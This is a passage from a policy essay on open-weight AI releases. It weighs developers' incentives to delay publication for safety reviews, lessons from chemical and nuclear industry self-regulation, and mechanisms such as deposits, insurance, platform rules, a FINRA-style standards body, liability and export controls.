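A start-up that may run out of money before its next model has a low *d*. The temptation to release early also varies by model. If releasing one unusually good model early would earn Alder 6 instead of 3, and the payoffs in later rounds stayed the same, *d* would have to be at least ¾. Retaliation is therefore least reliable for the models that would earn the most from an early release, which may also be the most capable ones.

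### What the game leaves out

Real developers have more than one rival. If ten developers each have a 90% chance of keeping their promise, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten keep it is about 35% (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). One breach is enough to put a dangerous model into circulation. Retaliation also works badly in a larger group. A company that responds to a breach by publishing its own models early takes customers from developers that kept their promise, and exposes the public to more unreviewed models.

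Breaches are often unclear, too. Suppose Birch publishes after two months and says that its tests finished ahead of schedule. If Alder wrongly treats this as cheating, it starts a permanent race. If Alder accepts the explanation, Birch may learn that it can cut every review by a month.

The table's figures also include only the developers' earnings, not the losses of, say, a hospital that criminals attack with an unreviewed model. This omission is especially serious if both developers would earn more without reviews. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race between two companies with such payoffs. In each round, an unsafe company moves 1.5 steps ahead and a safe one moves 1. Being unsafe earns a company 2.4 per round instead of 1.0 if its rival is safe, and 2.0 instead of 0.6 if its rival is unsafe. Each company therefore earns twice as much when both are unsafe as when both are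 safe. The only penalty for being unsafe is a growing risk to the company itself.

Alder and Birch should welcome a rule that forces both of them to wait, since it would raise their earnings from 2 to 3. Companies in the other race might well lobby against such a rule. Outsiders can't easily tell which race real developers are in. But if developers oppose even rules that would bind all their rivals equally, they may expect reviews to cost the whole industry money. In that case, a pact among themselves is unlikely to protect anyone else.

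Reviews also vary in how much they protect the public. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models a release in which attackers may be able to find a substitute for the withheld model, so waiting may delay only legitimate users. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) compares immediate public release with giving defenders a model first, which leaves attackers one generation behind. The benefit of that head start depended on how much better the new model was than the last one, not on how capable it was overall. A promise to wait therefore protects the public most when a model is a large improvement on the last one, which is also when the developer is likely to be most tempted to launch early.

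### How developers make money

Real developers, unlike Alder and Birch, have different businesses. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* points out that a company's source of income helps to predict its position on open weights. Nvidia gains from every model that creates demand for its chips. Since it sells chips to many rival developers, a three-month delay to one of its own models should cost it less than it would cost a start-up. But it would lose more from rules that reduced the number of open models, so it has a reason to campaign against such rules.

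Anthropic and OpenAI mainly sell access to models that nobody else has, so keeping their best weights private protects their income as well as the public. OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was behind the best closed models, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), and released the stronger, closed GPT-5 two days later. Meta, long a champion of open models, cited "novel safety concerns" when it suggested it might keep its most capable ones private, according to the same essay. Both companies may have been sincere, but outsiders learn little about a company's commitment to safety from a decision that also suits its business.

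Cloud companies such as Amazon can give away a model and charge for the computers that run it, and Thinking Machines charges for fine-tuning. Such companies can earn money from a model while its weights are still private, so they lose less by waiting. If hosted sales during the review added 1.5 to Alder's earnings, Alder would earn 4.5 by waiting and 4 by not waiting when Birch waited, and 2.5 and 2 when Birch didn't. Alder would then keep its promise even without a penalty for breaking it. Waiting is harder for a developer without a strong hosted business. Hedlin reports that some open-weight laboratories struggle to raise money because investors are wary of companies that give their weights away, and a company short of money has less reason to care about its reputation in three years' time.

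Concern for their reputation with business customers pushes developers to address some risks. A bank that builds on an open model will be angry if the model leaks the bank's records, so the developer has good reason to test for leaks. But the bank loses nothing when criminals use another copy of the model to attack a hospital, and it may never ask how the developer tested for hacking.

Fear of regulation could protect the hospital if developers believe that one serious incident would bring strict rules for all of them. But a company may also make promises in order to avoid regulation, and those promises only have to satisfy politicians.

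Staff have some influence because experienced researchers are scarce and can move to a rival. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive, and he returned within days. But they were defending Altman rather than a safety rule, and many had a financial stake in the company. Employees with shares also lose money when a rival launches first.

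### Would American restraint help China?

American developers and their supporters often argue that if they hold back, the world will build on Chinese models. In Hedlin's careful version of this argument, many businesses want models that they can adapt and run on their own systems, and open models are often cheaper, so the US can't win those customers with closed models alone. If American companies stopped releasing open models, China might spread more dangerous models worldwide. The US would also have less influence over safety, because it could not pass on new safeguards through its own open models, and a proposal for joint rules might look like an attempt to hold China back.

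Much of this argument against abandoning open weights is persuasive, but a review would only delay their release. The bank that wants to keep its records in-house will still want an American model that arrives three months late. Even the AI Frontiers essay, which opposes keeping open models behind closed ones, accepts that the government could, if necessary, require outside evaluations before release and have developers share the findings with CAISI or UK AISI.

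Publishing early also helps Chinese developers directly, because they can download the weights too. That matters less if they already have a model with the same abilities.

Still, delay costs developers money. On Raschka's measure of general ability, the leading American open model was already about 84 days behind the leading Chinese one in early December 2026. If every American developer added 90 days and no Chinese developer did, that gap would roughly double. Some customers would switch, and some might not come back. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 suggests that Chinese developers may be willing to wait a little, but it is weak evidence that they would match a 90-day delay.

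Governments can reduce the cost of waiting. Hedlin proposes that the US promise in advance to pay developers for open models that meet set standards for performance and safety, at a total cost of tens of billions of dollars. In Alder and Birch's game, a payment of more than 1 for completing the review would work as well as a penalty of more than 1 for skipping it. The payment would also give a developer a reason to prove that it had completed the review, whereas a penalty gives it a reason to hide a breach. But Hedlin's proposal is for American developers, so it would give Moonshot no reason to wait.

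### The chemical industry's promise

Other industries have tried to regulate themselves, and for some there is enough data to show whether it worked. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion of the whole American chemical industry fell, and in 1989 its trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt the programme's codes, which covered more than 100 management practices. But each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, much as AI developers choose their own risk thresholds.

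In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether members cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the reports of toxic chemical releases that American law requires from factories, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

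Members improved no faster than non-members. In some tests they improved more slowly, but the difference was not statistically significant in tests that controlled for fixed differences between companies. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had not expelled anyone for breaking the codes.

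Total toxicity-weighted emissions from the industry fell by nearly half over the period, and only the comparison with non-members showed that a member would have been wrong to credit the programme for its own falling pollution. Nobody has equivalent data on AI developers, so if the companies that signed the Joint Commitment release safer models in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the commitment was the reason.

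The programme may have done better on accidents than on pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. A different statistical method gave a much smaller estimate of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. One possible reason for the difference between accidents and pollution is that an accident can wreck a company's own plant and injure its staff, while pollution mostly harms its neighbours. Misuse of open weights is more like pollution, because it mostly harms people outside the company that developed them.

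From 2005, the association required members to have outside auditors certify them. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) found no discernible average effect on emissions in data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. These results don't rule out a small benefit, but they weaken the case for expecting outside audits to fix a weak promise.

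This may be partly because the auditors certified that a company had a system for managing its environmental and safety goals, but did not hold it to any particular level of emissions. The Joint Commitment has a similar weakness, since its auditors assess controls and not models.

The trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, says its members' employee safety record in 2024 was almost three times better than that of the chemical business overall. Even if that is true, the programme may not be the cause, because the companies that join differ from those that don't.

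Responsible Care did help the industry's reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) studied how an accident at one chemical company affected the share prices of others. The other companies' shares typically lost about 0.3% before Bhopal and 1.1% afterwards, but the loss became negligible once the programme had begun. Barnett and King think members' greater openness with the public may explain the change. That is a success for a company worried about its share price, even if its factories are no cleaner. A joint AI pledge could likewise calm investors and politicians after an incident without making the next release safer.

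### The nuclear industry's inspectors

The American nuclear industry is the usual example of self-regulation that worked. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. They feared that another accident anywhere could close all their plants.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. INPO inspected every site every two years and graded it from 1, the best, to 5. About 20 people took part in each inspection, including staff on loan from other power companies, and the process took five to six weeks. Once a year, INPO's president read out all the grades to the 26 chief executives in a private room, and anyone whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot.

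Plants faced financial pressure as well as embarrassment. The mutual insurer that covers damage to nuclear plants charged less for sites with top grades and required its customers to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) says that the institute had never needed to suspend a member, but that suspension would make it harder for a company to get insurance. A separate insurance pool provides the coverage for harm to the public that federal law requires plants to carry. That pool also inspects sites, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that the pool's safety ratings tend to agree with INPO's.

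The government could also close a plant. In the 1980s, INPO repeatedly warned the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania about safety problems, including workers asleep on the job. Its concerns prompted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to order a shutdown. When the owner submitted a recovery plan, a panel that INPO convened condemned it, and several top executives eventually lost their jobs.

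Plants did improve. According to INPO, a typical plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s, but by 2007 most had none. INPO can't take all the credit, because the NRC was supervising the same plants. Better safety also made the companies money, so INPO was often asking them to do things that would pay for themselves. An INPO executive said that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

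### What open-weight developers could copy

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that civilian nuclear power is a good parallel for AI because failures in either industry could cause more harm than ordinary compensation can cover. But the success of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) depended on several conditions, only some of which apply to open-weight developers.

| What helped INPO | Does it apply to open weights? |
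|---|---|
| One company's accident could ruin the others | Partly. A disaster could bring rules for every open model, but nobody may be able to trace it to a particular one |
| There were few members, and regulation limited competition between them | Only in part. Few developers publish leading models, but they compete directly and across borders |
| Safer plants earned more | Sometimes. A review may find faults that customers would have noticed, but it also delays the launch |
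| Insurers expected membership | No. A developer can publish weights without any insurance |
| A regulator could shut a plant | Only before release. Nobody can shut down every copy of a model afterwards |
| Inspectors came back every two years | Only for the developer's methods. Later visits can improve the next model, but can't recall the last one |

Developers could copy the inspections fairly easily. Several companies could lend experts to test a rival's model before release, under rules that protected the rival's trade secrets, and the experts would report to all the chief executives. This might work well among a handful of American companies that already know one another. But a company could learn about a rival's unreleased model this way, and competition law might limit what the companies could agree to do about a bad result.

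Newcomers would be harder to recruit. Even INPO has this problem now that start-ups are designing new kinds of reactor. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) reports that some want to protect their designs, so INPO is drafting confidentiality agreements with them. A reactor takes years to build and needs insurance before it runs, so insurers may eventually push these companies to cooperate. Insurers would have less time to push an AI start-up, which can publish its weights on the day it finishes training.

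INPO's private grades were also useful mainly because the NRC and the insurers could act on serious problems. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King argues that effective programmes have clear, impartial checks and discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government action. Secret grading would be the easier part of INPO's system for a club of AI developers to copy, but the grades would be much less useful if nobody outside the club could delay a release.

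It also matters whether the organisation chosen for the job lobbies for the industry. The National Commission warned oil companies against choosing the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote the industry's safety standards while lobbying against stricter regulation. One industry representative said its standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". INPO, by contrast, does not campaign for nuclear power. Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance, launched in July 2026 with more than 25 other companies, calls for regulatory support for open models, so it would be a poor choice to judge whether one of its members should hold a model back.

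## What could make the promises binding?

A sanction is most useful while the developer still holds the only copy of the weights. Its effect also depends on who can trigger it, whether it applies to developers that never promised anything, and whether the penalty for a breach outweighs the gain from an early release. Private arrangements can start quickly but mostly bind companies that accept them. Laws can cover more developers, but they raise harder questions about free speech, small developers and foreign models.

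### Promises that are harder to drop

A developer can start by publishing a precise stop condition, like the one in the sample gate. A state attorney general could much more easily prove that a company released a model above a stated score than prove that it acted irresponsibly. If a large developer puts the condition in its safety framework, California law already requires the developer to follow it, and New York law will from January.

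But the developer can rewrite its framework. To make that less tempting, it could promise that any looser rule will apply only to models it starts training at least six months after the change. Managers who want to launch this month's model would then gain nothing by loosening the rule.

A contract can stop the developer from dropping even that promise, provided the other party wants to enforce it. A customer may give up its rights for a discount, but a charity set up to enforce the promise could have rules against selling its consent. To make the contract enforceable, the charity would have to give the developer something in return, such as help with testing. It could then ask a court to block a release.

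Investors can ask for similar terms before they provide funding. A lender could demand immediate repayment if the company publishes weights without finishing its review, or shareholders could require a particular director's consent to a release. Investors can also waive these terms, and are most likely to do so when an early release looks very profitable.

### A deposit the developer can lose

Suppose Alder, one of the two companies in the earlier game, would gain $10 million by skipping a three-month review. Before testing begins, it pays $15 million to a trustee, such as a bank, under three rules:

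1. If a named auditor certifies that the review is complete and the model did not reach the stop condition, the trustee returns the money.
2. If Alder abandons the release, the trustee returns the money after a year, as long as the weights are still private.
3. If the weights appear in public without a certificate, the trustee pays the money to a fund that helps hospitals and open-source projects fix their software.

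Alder would now lose $5 million overall by releasing early. The trustee only has to check whether the weights are public and whether there is a certificate. It doesn't have to prove that anyone was harmed or work out what Alder's managers intended. Because this breach is easy to detect, the deposit can be much smaller than a fine that the authorities might never impose.

A company that keeps its promise loses only the use of its deposit for three months. The table is based on an 8% annual cost of tying up money and a deposit of one and a half times the profit from an early release.

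| Profit from releasing early | Deposit | Cost if the developer waits | Net loss if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $15 million | $0.3 million | $5 million |
| $30 million | $45 million | $0.9 million | $15 million |
| $200 million | $300 million | $6 million | $100 million |

Most start-ups could not afford the deposit in the last row. Alder also has to choose the amount before it knows how good the model is. If the model proves to be worth $40 million in early sales, Alder can publish it, lose the $15 million deposit and still be $25 million ahead. The agreement could require a larger deposit if early test scores are unusually high.

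The auditor is another weak point, because Alder would rather pay for a false certificate than lose its deposit. If Alder had a one-in-four chance of getting one, its expected loss would be $11.25 million, which would still deter it. With a one-in-two chance, the expected loss would be $7.5 million, and releasing early would be profitable. Alder should therefore have to name the auditor and fix the fee before testing starts. None of the forfeited money should go to the auditor, who would otherwise profit from refusing a certificate.

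The agreement also has to cover modified models and theft. Alder could train the model slightly more and publish it under a new name, so the deposit should cover every model built on the same base weights. If the trustee returned the money whenever Alder blamed a thief for publishing the weights, Alder could stage a leak. Taking the money even after a real theft would punish a company that had done nothing wrong, but that rule is simpler and would give Alder a strong reason to protect its weights.

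American courts often refuse to enforce a contract term that punishes a breach instead of estimating the loss it causes. Alder might sue to get its money back on those grounds, so lawyers for Alder and the trustee would have to draft the payment term carefully. But Alder would have to bring the case, since the trustee would already have the money.

Alder would still be reluctant to make a deposit on its own, because waiting would cost it $10 million if its rival Birch released early. Alder could make its deposit conditional on Birch making one too. But the two companies would then be agreeing to delay competing products, which might break competition law.

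### When rivals agree to wait

Felstead (2025) examines antitrust risks, including agreements to restrict output, divide markets or share sensitive information. Alder and Birch's arrangement looks like an agreement to restrict output, because customers would have to wait for both models. A good motive might not protect them. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding to keep buildings safe.

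Uncertainty about how regulators will react can discourage cooperation between developers. According to Lawfare, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public, possibly because they feared that work on unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention. That restriction would make joint testing nearly useless for deciding whether to publish a model's weights.

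*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a proposed bill that would keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. A good exemption would let rivals share the results of dangerous-capability tests and agree on stop conditions, but not on prices or on how long to hold back models that have passed. Without those limits, established companies could use a safety agreement to slow down competition.

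Companies can avoid part of the problem if someone else requires the deposit. For example, a large customer could demand one from every supplier, so Alder and Birch would not have to discuss their launch dates.

### Insurers and hosting platforms

An insurer could refuse to cover harm from an open-weight model, or charge more, unless the developer completes a review. The insurer would then have a reason to check the review before release. Nuclear insurers similarly charged less for plants with good INPO grades.

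But open-weight developers don't have to buy insurance, and insurers may prefer to avoid the risk. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurers also care only about claims they might have to pay, so they have little reason to insist on expensive tests of a model's hacking ability if victims can rarely prove which model the attackers used.

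Hosting platforms have more immediate leverage. Hugging Face could refuse to list a very capable new model until the developer uploads a review record. In the record, the developer would name the outside evaluator, state whether the evaluator tested a copy with the safeguards removed, and include a checksum of the files. Moonshot would have to comply to reach Hugging Face's users, even though it never signed the Joint Commitment.

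The platform could avoid reviewing millions of small models by applying the rule only to new base models above a certain level of ability. People who upload modified versions could link to the original record, so a university that fine-tunes a model for medical translation would have almost nothing extra to do. The platform would still need to watch for modified versions whose dangerous abilities are much greater than the original's.

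A developer that refused could distribute its model on another site or through BitTorrent, which Mistral used to release Mixtral 8x7b. ModelScope, run by the Chinese company Alibaba, might accept models that Hugging Face had rejected. Hugging Face may also hesitate to reject popular models because it benefits from hosting them.

Companies that run open models for other people could apply the same rule by refusing to run a model with no review record. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act against misuse. Such refusals would not stop a criminal group from running a model on its own servers.

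### A standards body modelled on FINRA

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a new American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026). Industry would provide most of its money, but its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source AI. The body would write test procedures and assess models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and other high-risk areas.

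At first, developers would voluntarily submit frontier models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US. Hassabis says the rules could cover open and closed models from any country, but models below the frontier would be exempt.

The proposal is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbroking firms. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules, licenses professionals and is funded by its members' fees. Its power comes from the law, which requires most firms that buy and sell securities for the public to join, so a firm that dislikes the rules can't resign and keep doing that business. FINRA can fine its members,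 suspend them or bar people from the industry.

FINRA also answers to a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which approves most of its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A similar limit would be a serious problem for an AI standards body if a developer could publish its weights during the review. The law would have to bar the developer from publishing them until a government agency made the final decision.

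In the voluntary stage that Hassabis proposes, developers would not have to join and could leave without penalty. Moonshot could stay out, and a member could publish a model that had failed its review. The later stage would be much closer to FINRA, but it would need a law or some other source of public authority.

### Support for the plan, and its critics

Hassabis's proposed watchdog quickly won support from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and from David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, who usually opposes AI licensing. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, cites a Bloomberg report that the administration was considering such a body under the SEC. Hassabis hoped the watchdog would be operating by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

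By September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before deployment. Rubio-Licht (2026), citing CNN, says in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Hassabis's essay had prompted the talks. The Joint Commitment, made later that month, is weaker because each company hires its own auditor.

FINRA's record is a warning. Kahn quotes Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, as saying that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to follow the rules properly. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but labelled none in the first year, although the consulting firm SLCG identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label.

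Another worry is that the largest AI companies would control a body they paid for. Google earns money from closed models and might benefit from rules that delay open ones. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that large American laboratories are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open models threaten their business. The warnings could still be true, but the conflict of interest is a good reason not to let these companies choose the tests.

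In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare AI companies that fund their own evaluators with the banks that paid for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. They want only non-industry money to pay for defining "safe" and "tested", while AI companies pay for shared testing equipment. Independent institutions would carry out the evaluations. Companies would commit money and model access for several years in the same agreement, so they couldn't withdraw either after a bad result.

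They also recommend certifying a company's methods and monitoring its models continuously, because a single test soon goes out of date. This approach suits hosted models better than open-weight models, for which the test before release matters most.

The definition of "frontier" matters at least as much. Hassabis wants the body to update its benchmark thresholds as AI improves. That could leave out open models that trail the best closed ones, as the July 2023 White House commitments did. For open-weight models, the body should also set thresholds for dangerous abilities and change them only when society's defences improve.

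Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers a federal agency that could block releases from its first day. It would resemble the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they carry passengers. Such an agency would suit open weights better than a voluntary trial period, during which a company could publish a model that nobody can recall, but it would probably take longer to set up.

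### Using government contracts

A government can promise to buy AI services only from developers that complete their reviews. It could require reviews of every very capable model a company publishes, not just the one it is buying. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell a lot to governments, so losing eligibility could cost them far more than California's maximum fine.

False statements could cost even more, because under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly deceives the US government to get paid can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. An employee can sue over the fraud on the government's behalf and receive part of the money recovered. If a contract made payment depend on an outside review, an employee who knew the review had never happened would have a strong reason to come forward.

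The condition has to apply before the release, so a contract could require the developer to file the evaluator's report 14 days before publishing any weights. Officials could then warn the developer if it was about to lose its eligibility. But the condition would not affect companies with no government customers, or most Chinese developers. Small American developers might also struggle with the paperwork, so the government should pay for the evaluation if it wants them to compete.

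### The Manhattan Institute's safe harbour

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, proposed a bargain in October 2026. AI companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. Under Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, a company that wanted this protection would have to accept two conditions:

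- It would release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule.
- Each version would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

The institute argues that businesses choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are irregular and so hard to plan around. Regular releases would let many hosting companies offer the same American model and compete on price. Developers could cooperate at the frontier, and the public would get more competition among less advanced models.

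The second condition is the valuable one for safety, because the evaluation would come before publication and a failure would have a clear consequence. It could also turn a vague promise of outside testing into a requirement for getting something that companies want.

The schedule could, however, give companies a reason to influence evaluations. If a company risked losing its protection whenever a release was late, it would press evaluators to approve the model. If a failed evaluation excused it from publishing, a company that preferred to keep its weights private might be happy to fail. Evaluators would have to resist pressure to pass or fail a model, so they should choose their own tests. A company that failed should have to show what it was doing to make a safer version.

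The plan could also increase the number of dangerous models in circulation. Companies that now keep even their older models closed would have to publish some of them, and several releases that each passed review could together increase risk greatly. A developer that didn't need to cooperate with its rivals could also ignore the plan.

A different kind of safe harbour would protect developers from lawsuits if they followed approved practices. That would reward developers for completing a review, but it might also protect a company that passed a weak test and then caused a disaster. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) considers liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, an important backstop for other safety duties. A better compromise would let courts treat a completed review as evidence of care, but not as a complete defence.

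### Liability for skipping a review

A legislature could make developers liable for harm if they publish weights without completing a review they promised. To help victims, the law could require the developer to prove that the missing review would have made no difference. It could also impose a fixed penalty for skipping the review, so that authorities could act before anyone is harmed.

A rule that covered only promised reviews would discourage developers from promising any. The law should therefore require some review of every very capable model, and use the developer's promise only to fill in the details.

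Even a strict law might not deter a small company from skipping a review. Suppose skipping it adds a 1% chance of a disaster costing $5 billion, which is an expected harm of $50 million. A company worth $200 million can't pay more than that, so its own expected loss is only $2 million. If releasing early earns $10 million, the company still gains by taking the risk.

Compulsory insurance could change that. An insurer responsible for the first $2 billion in damages would expect to pay an extra $20 million if the developer skipped its review. It could raise the premium by that much before the release, making it cheaper for the developer to wait for the review. The insurer would need a good estimate of the risk, which nobody has yet, and victims would still need to show that the developer's model was involved.

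### Mandatory review

A law could require outside review of every model above a certain level of dangerous ability, whether or not its developer had promised one. NTIA advised the government in 2024 to set criteria for choosing which models need testing before their weights become widely available.

The effect of a required review depends heavily on what happens if the reviewer runs out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a federal framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. Developers could also release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. Suppose three developers submit models on the same day, CAISI has one team, and each assessment takes 22 days. With a 30-day deadline, CAISI would finish the first assessment in time, but the developers of the other two models could release them before testing was complete.

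A better rule for open weights would treat hosting a model differently from publishing its weights. After 30 days, the developer could sell access to the model on its own servers but would have to keep the weights private until the evaluation was complete. The developer could earn some money while it waited, and officials could still act on what they found. This resembles the tiered approach of Özcan and colleagues, who want decisions about openness to depend on demonstrated safety.

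The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives, would require frontier companies to embed outside evaluators. OpenAI supports it. But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. Bogen also wants companies to have a duty to fix the problems testers find, and a way to report failed checks to people outside the company.

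The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* argues against mandatory testing because people can modify an open model within days, so a government test might soon be obsolete yet still give users false confidence. It also argues that the cost of testing would favour large companies.

The first point is a good argument against certifying a model as safe forever, but a weaker one against worst-case testing, which is meant to allow for later changes. The burden on small companies is real, but a threshold based on dangerous abilities would exempt most of their models. A small company's model can do as much damage as an equally capable model from a large company, so companies shouldn't be exempt just because they are small.

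### Is publishing weights free speech?

A law requiring developers to get permission before publishing weights may conflict with the First Amendment. In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* that source code for encryption software is protected speech because programmers use code to exchange ideas. Developers could argue that researchers use weights in the same way. The government could reply that weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads and that people mostly use to run a machine.

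*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. If courts treat weights as speech, a ban before publication would be a prior restraint, which American courts almost never allow. The government would probably need strong evidence of immediate and irreparable harm. A test showing that a particular model can help an amateur make a biological weapon would be much better evidence than a general fear of open models.

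A law on open-weight releases could follow the Supreme Court's rules for film censorship. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Court required censors to decide quickly, go to court if they wanted to ban a film, and prove their case there. The law could likewise give officials a short deadline to seek a court order blocking a release, and require the developer to keep the weights private until a judge ruled.

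Private promises are easier to defend against free-speech challenges. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent a man from suing newspapers that had promised to keep his name secret and then published it, because the law on broken promises applied generally. A developer that had agreed to forfeit a deposit if it broke its promise would therefore have a weak free-speech defence. A court order blocking publication would still raise a harder question than making the developer pay afterwards.

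Federal regulation faces legal obstacles besides free speech. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. A clear new law from Congress would be safer than relying on a broad reading of an existing one.

### Where export controls can work

Export controls can take effect quickly. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the US. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

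That order worked because Anthropic still controlled the models. Khawam argues that export controls can reduce the risks of open weights only at the right chokepoints, since developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. The clearest chokepoint is an American developer that still holds the only copy. Another is the supply of advanced chips, which foreign developers need to train large models and many users need to run them.

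Earlier American rules did not cover the first chokepoint. The January 2025 controls applied to the weights of some very large closed models but excluded published weights, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). A developer could escape the controls by publishing its model's weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the controls. A new rule could require a licence before publication, but it would face the free-speech objection directly.

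American controls can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights it trained in China. Lawfare points out that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order to Anthropic. Customers who had just lost access to an American model could download a new Chinese one, though the timing doesn't show that the order caused the release. Some officials have suggested using export controls to restrict Chinese models inside the US. Just Security calls this idea "puzzling" because Americans would be importing the models.

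Chinese rules are the most direct way to govern Chinese releases. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" for open-weight models. If Beijing required strict review of the most capable models, it could act before publication in a way that Washington can't. Elon Musk has proposed that American companies and three or four leading Chinese ones test each other's models before release. Each side would have to trust the other with unreleased models, so a narrower agreement on common tests and stop conditions may be easier to reach.

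### The mechanisms compared

The table assumes sensible versions of each mechanism.

| Mechanism | Can it act before the weights are out? | Who can set it in motion? | Does it reach developers that signed nothing? | What does a breach cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public stop condition | Yes, if the developer obeys it | The developer; sometimes a state attorney general | No | Reputation; sometimes a fine |
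| Contract | Yes, through a court order | The customer, investor or charity that holds the promise | No | Damages, or early repayment of a loan |
| Deposit | It deters but cannot block | The trustee | No | The deposit |
| Insurance terms | Yes, through the price or refusal of cover | The insurer | Only if the law requires insurance | A higher premium or no cover |
| Platform rules | Yes, on that platform | The platform | Yes, if they want to use it | Lost users and publicity |
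| Voluntary standards body | Only if the developer cooperates | The developer | No | Reputation or membership |
| Standards body with legal powers | Yes | The body, with a public agency | Yes, if they operate in the US market | Fines or loss of market access |
| Government contracts | Yes, through a warning or lost eligibility | The government; employees can report fraud | Only if they want government business | Lost contracts; triple damages for fraud |
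| Antitrust safe harbour | Yes, through the required evaluation | The evaluator and the government | No | Loss of antitrust protection |
| Liability | It deters but rarely blocks | Injured people or public officials | Yes, if a court can reach them | Damages, up to what the company or its insurer can pay |
| Mandatory review | Yes, if publication needs approval | A public agency | Yes, within its jurisdiction | Fines or a court order |
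| Export controls | Yes, while the weights are private | The US government | Yes, for American developers; indirectly for foreign ones that need American chips | Civil or criminal penalties |
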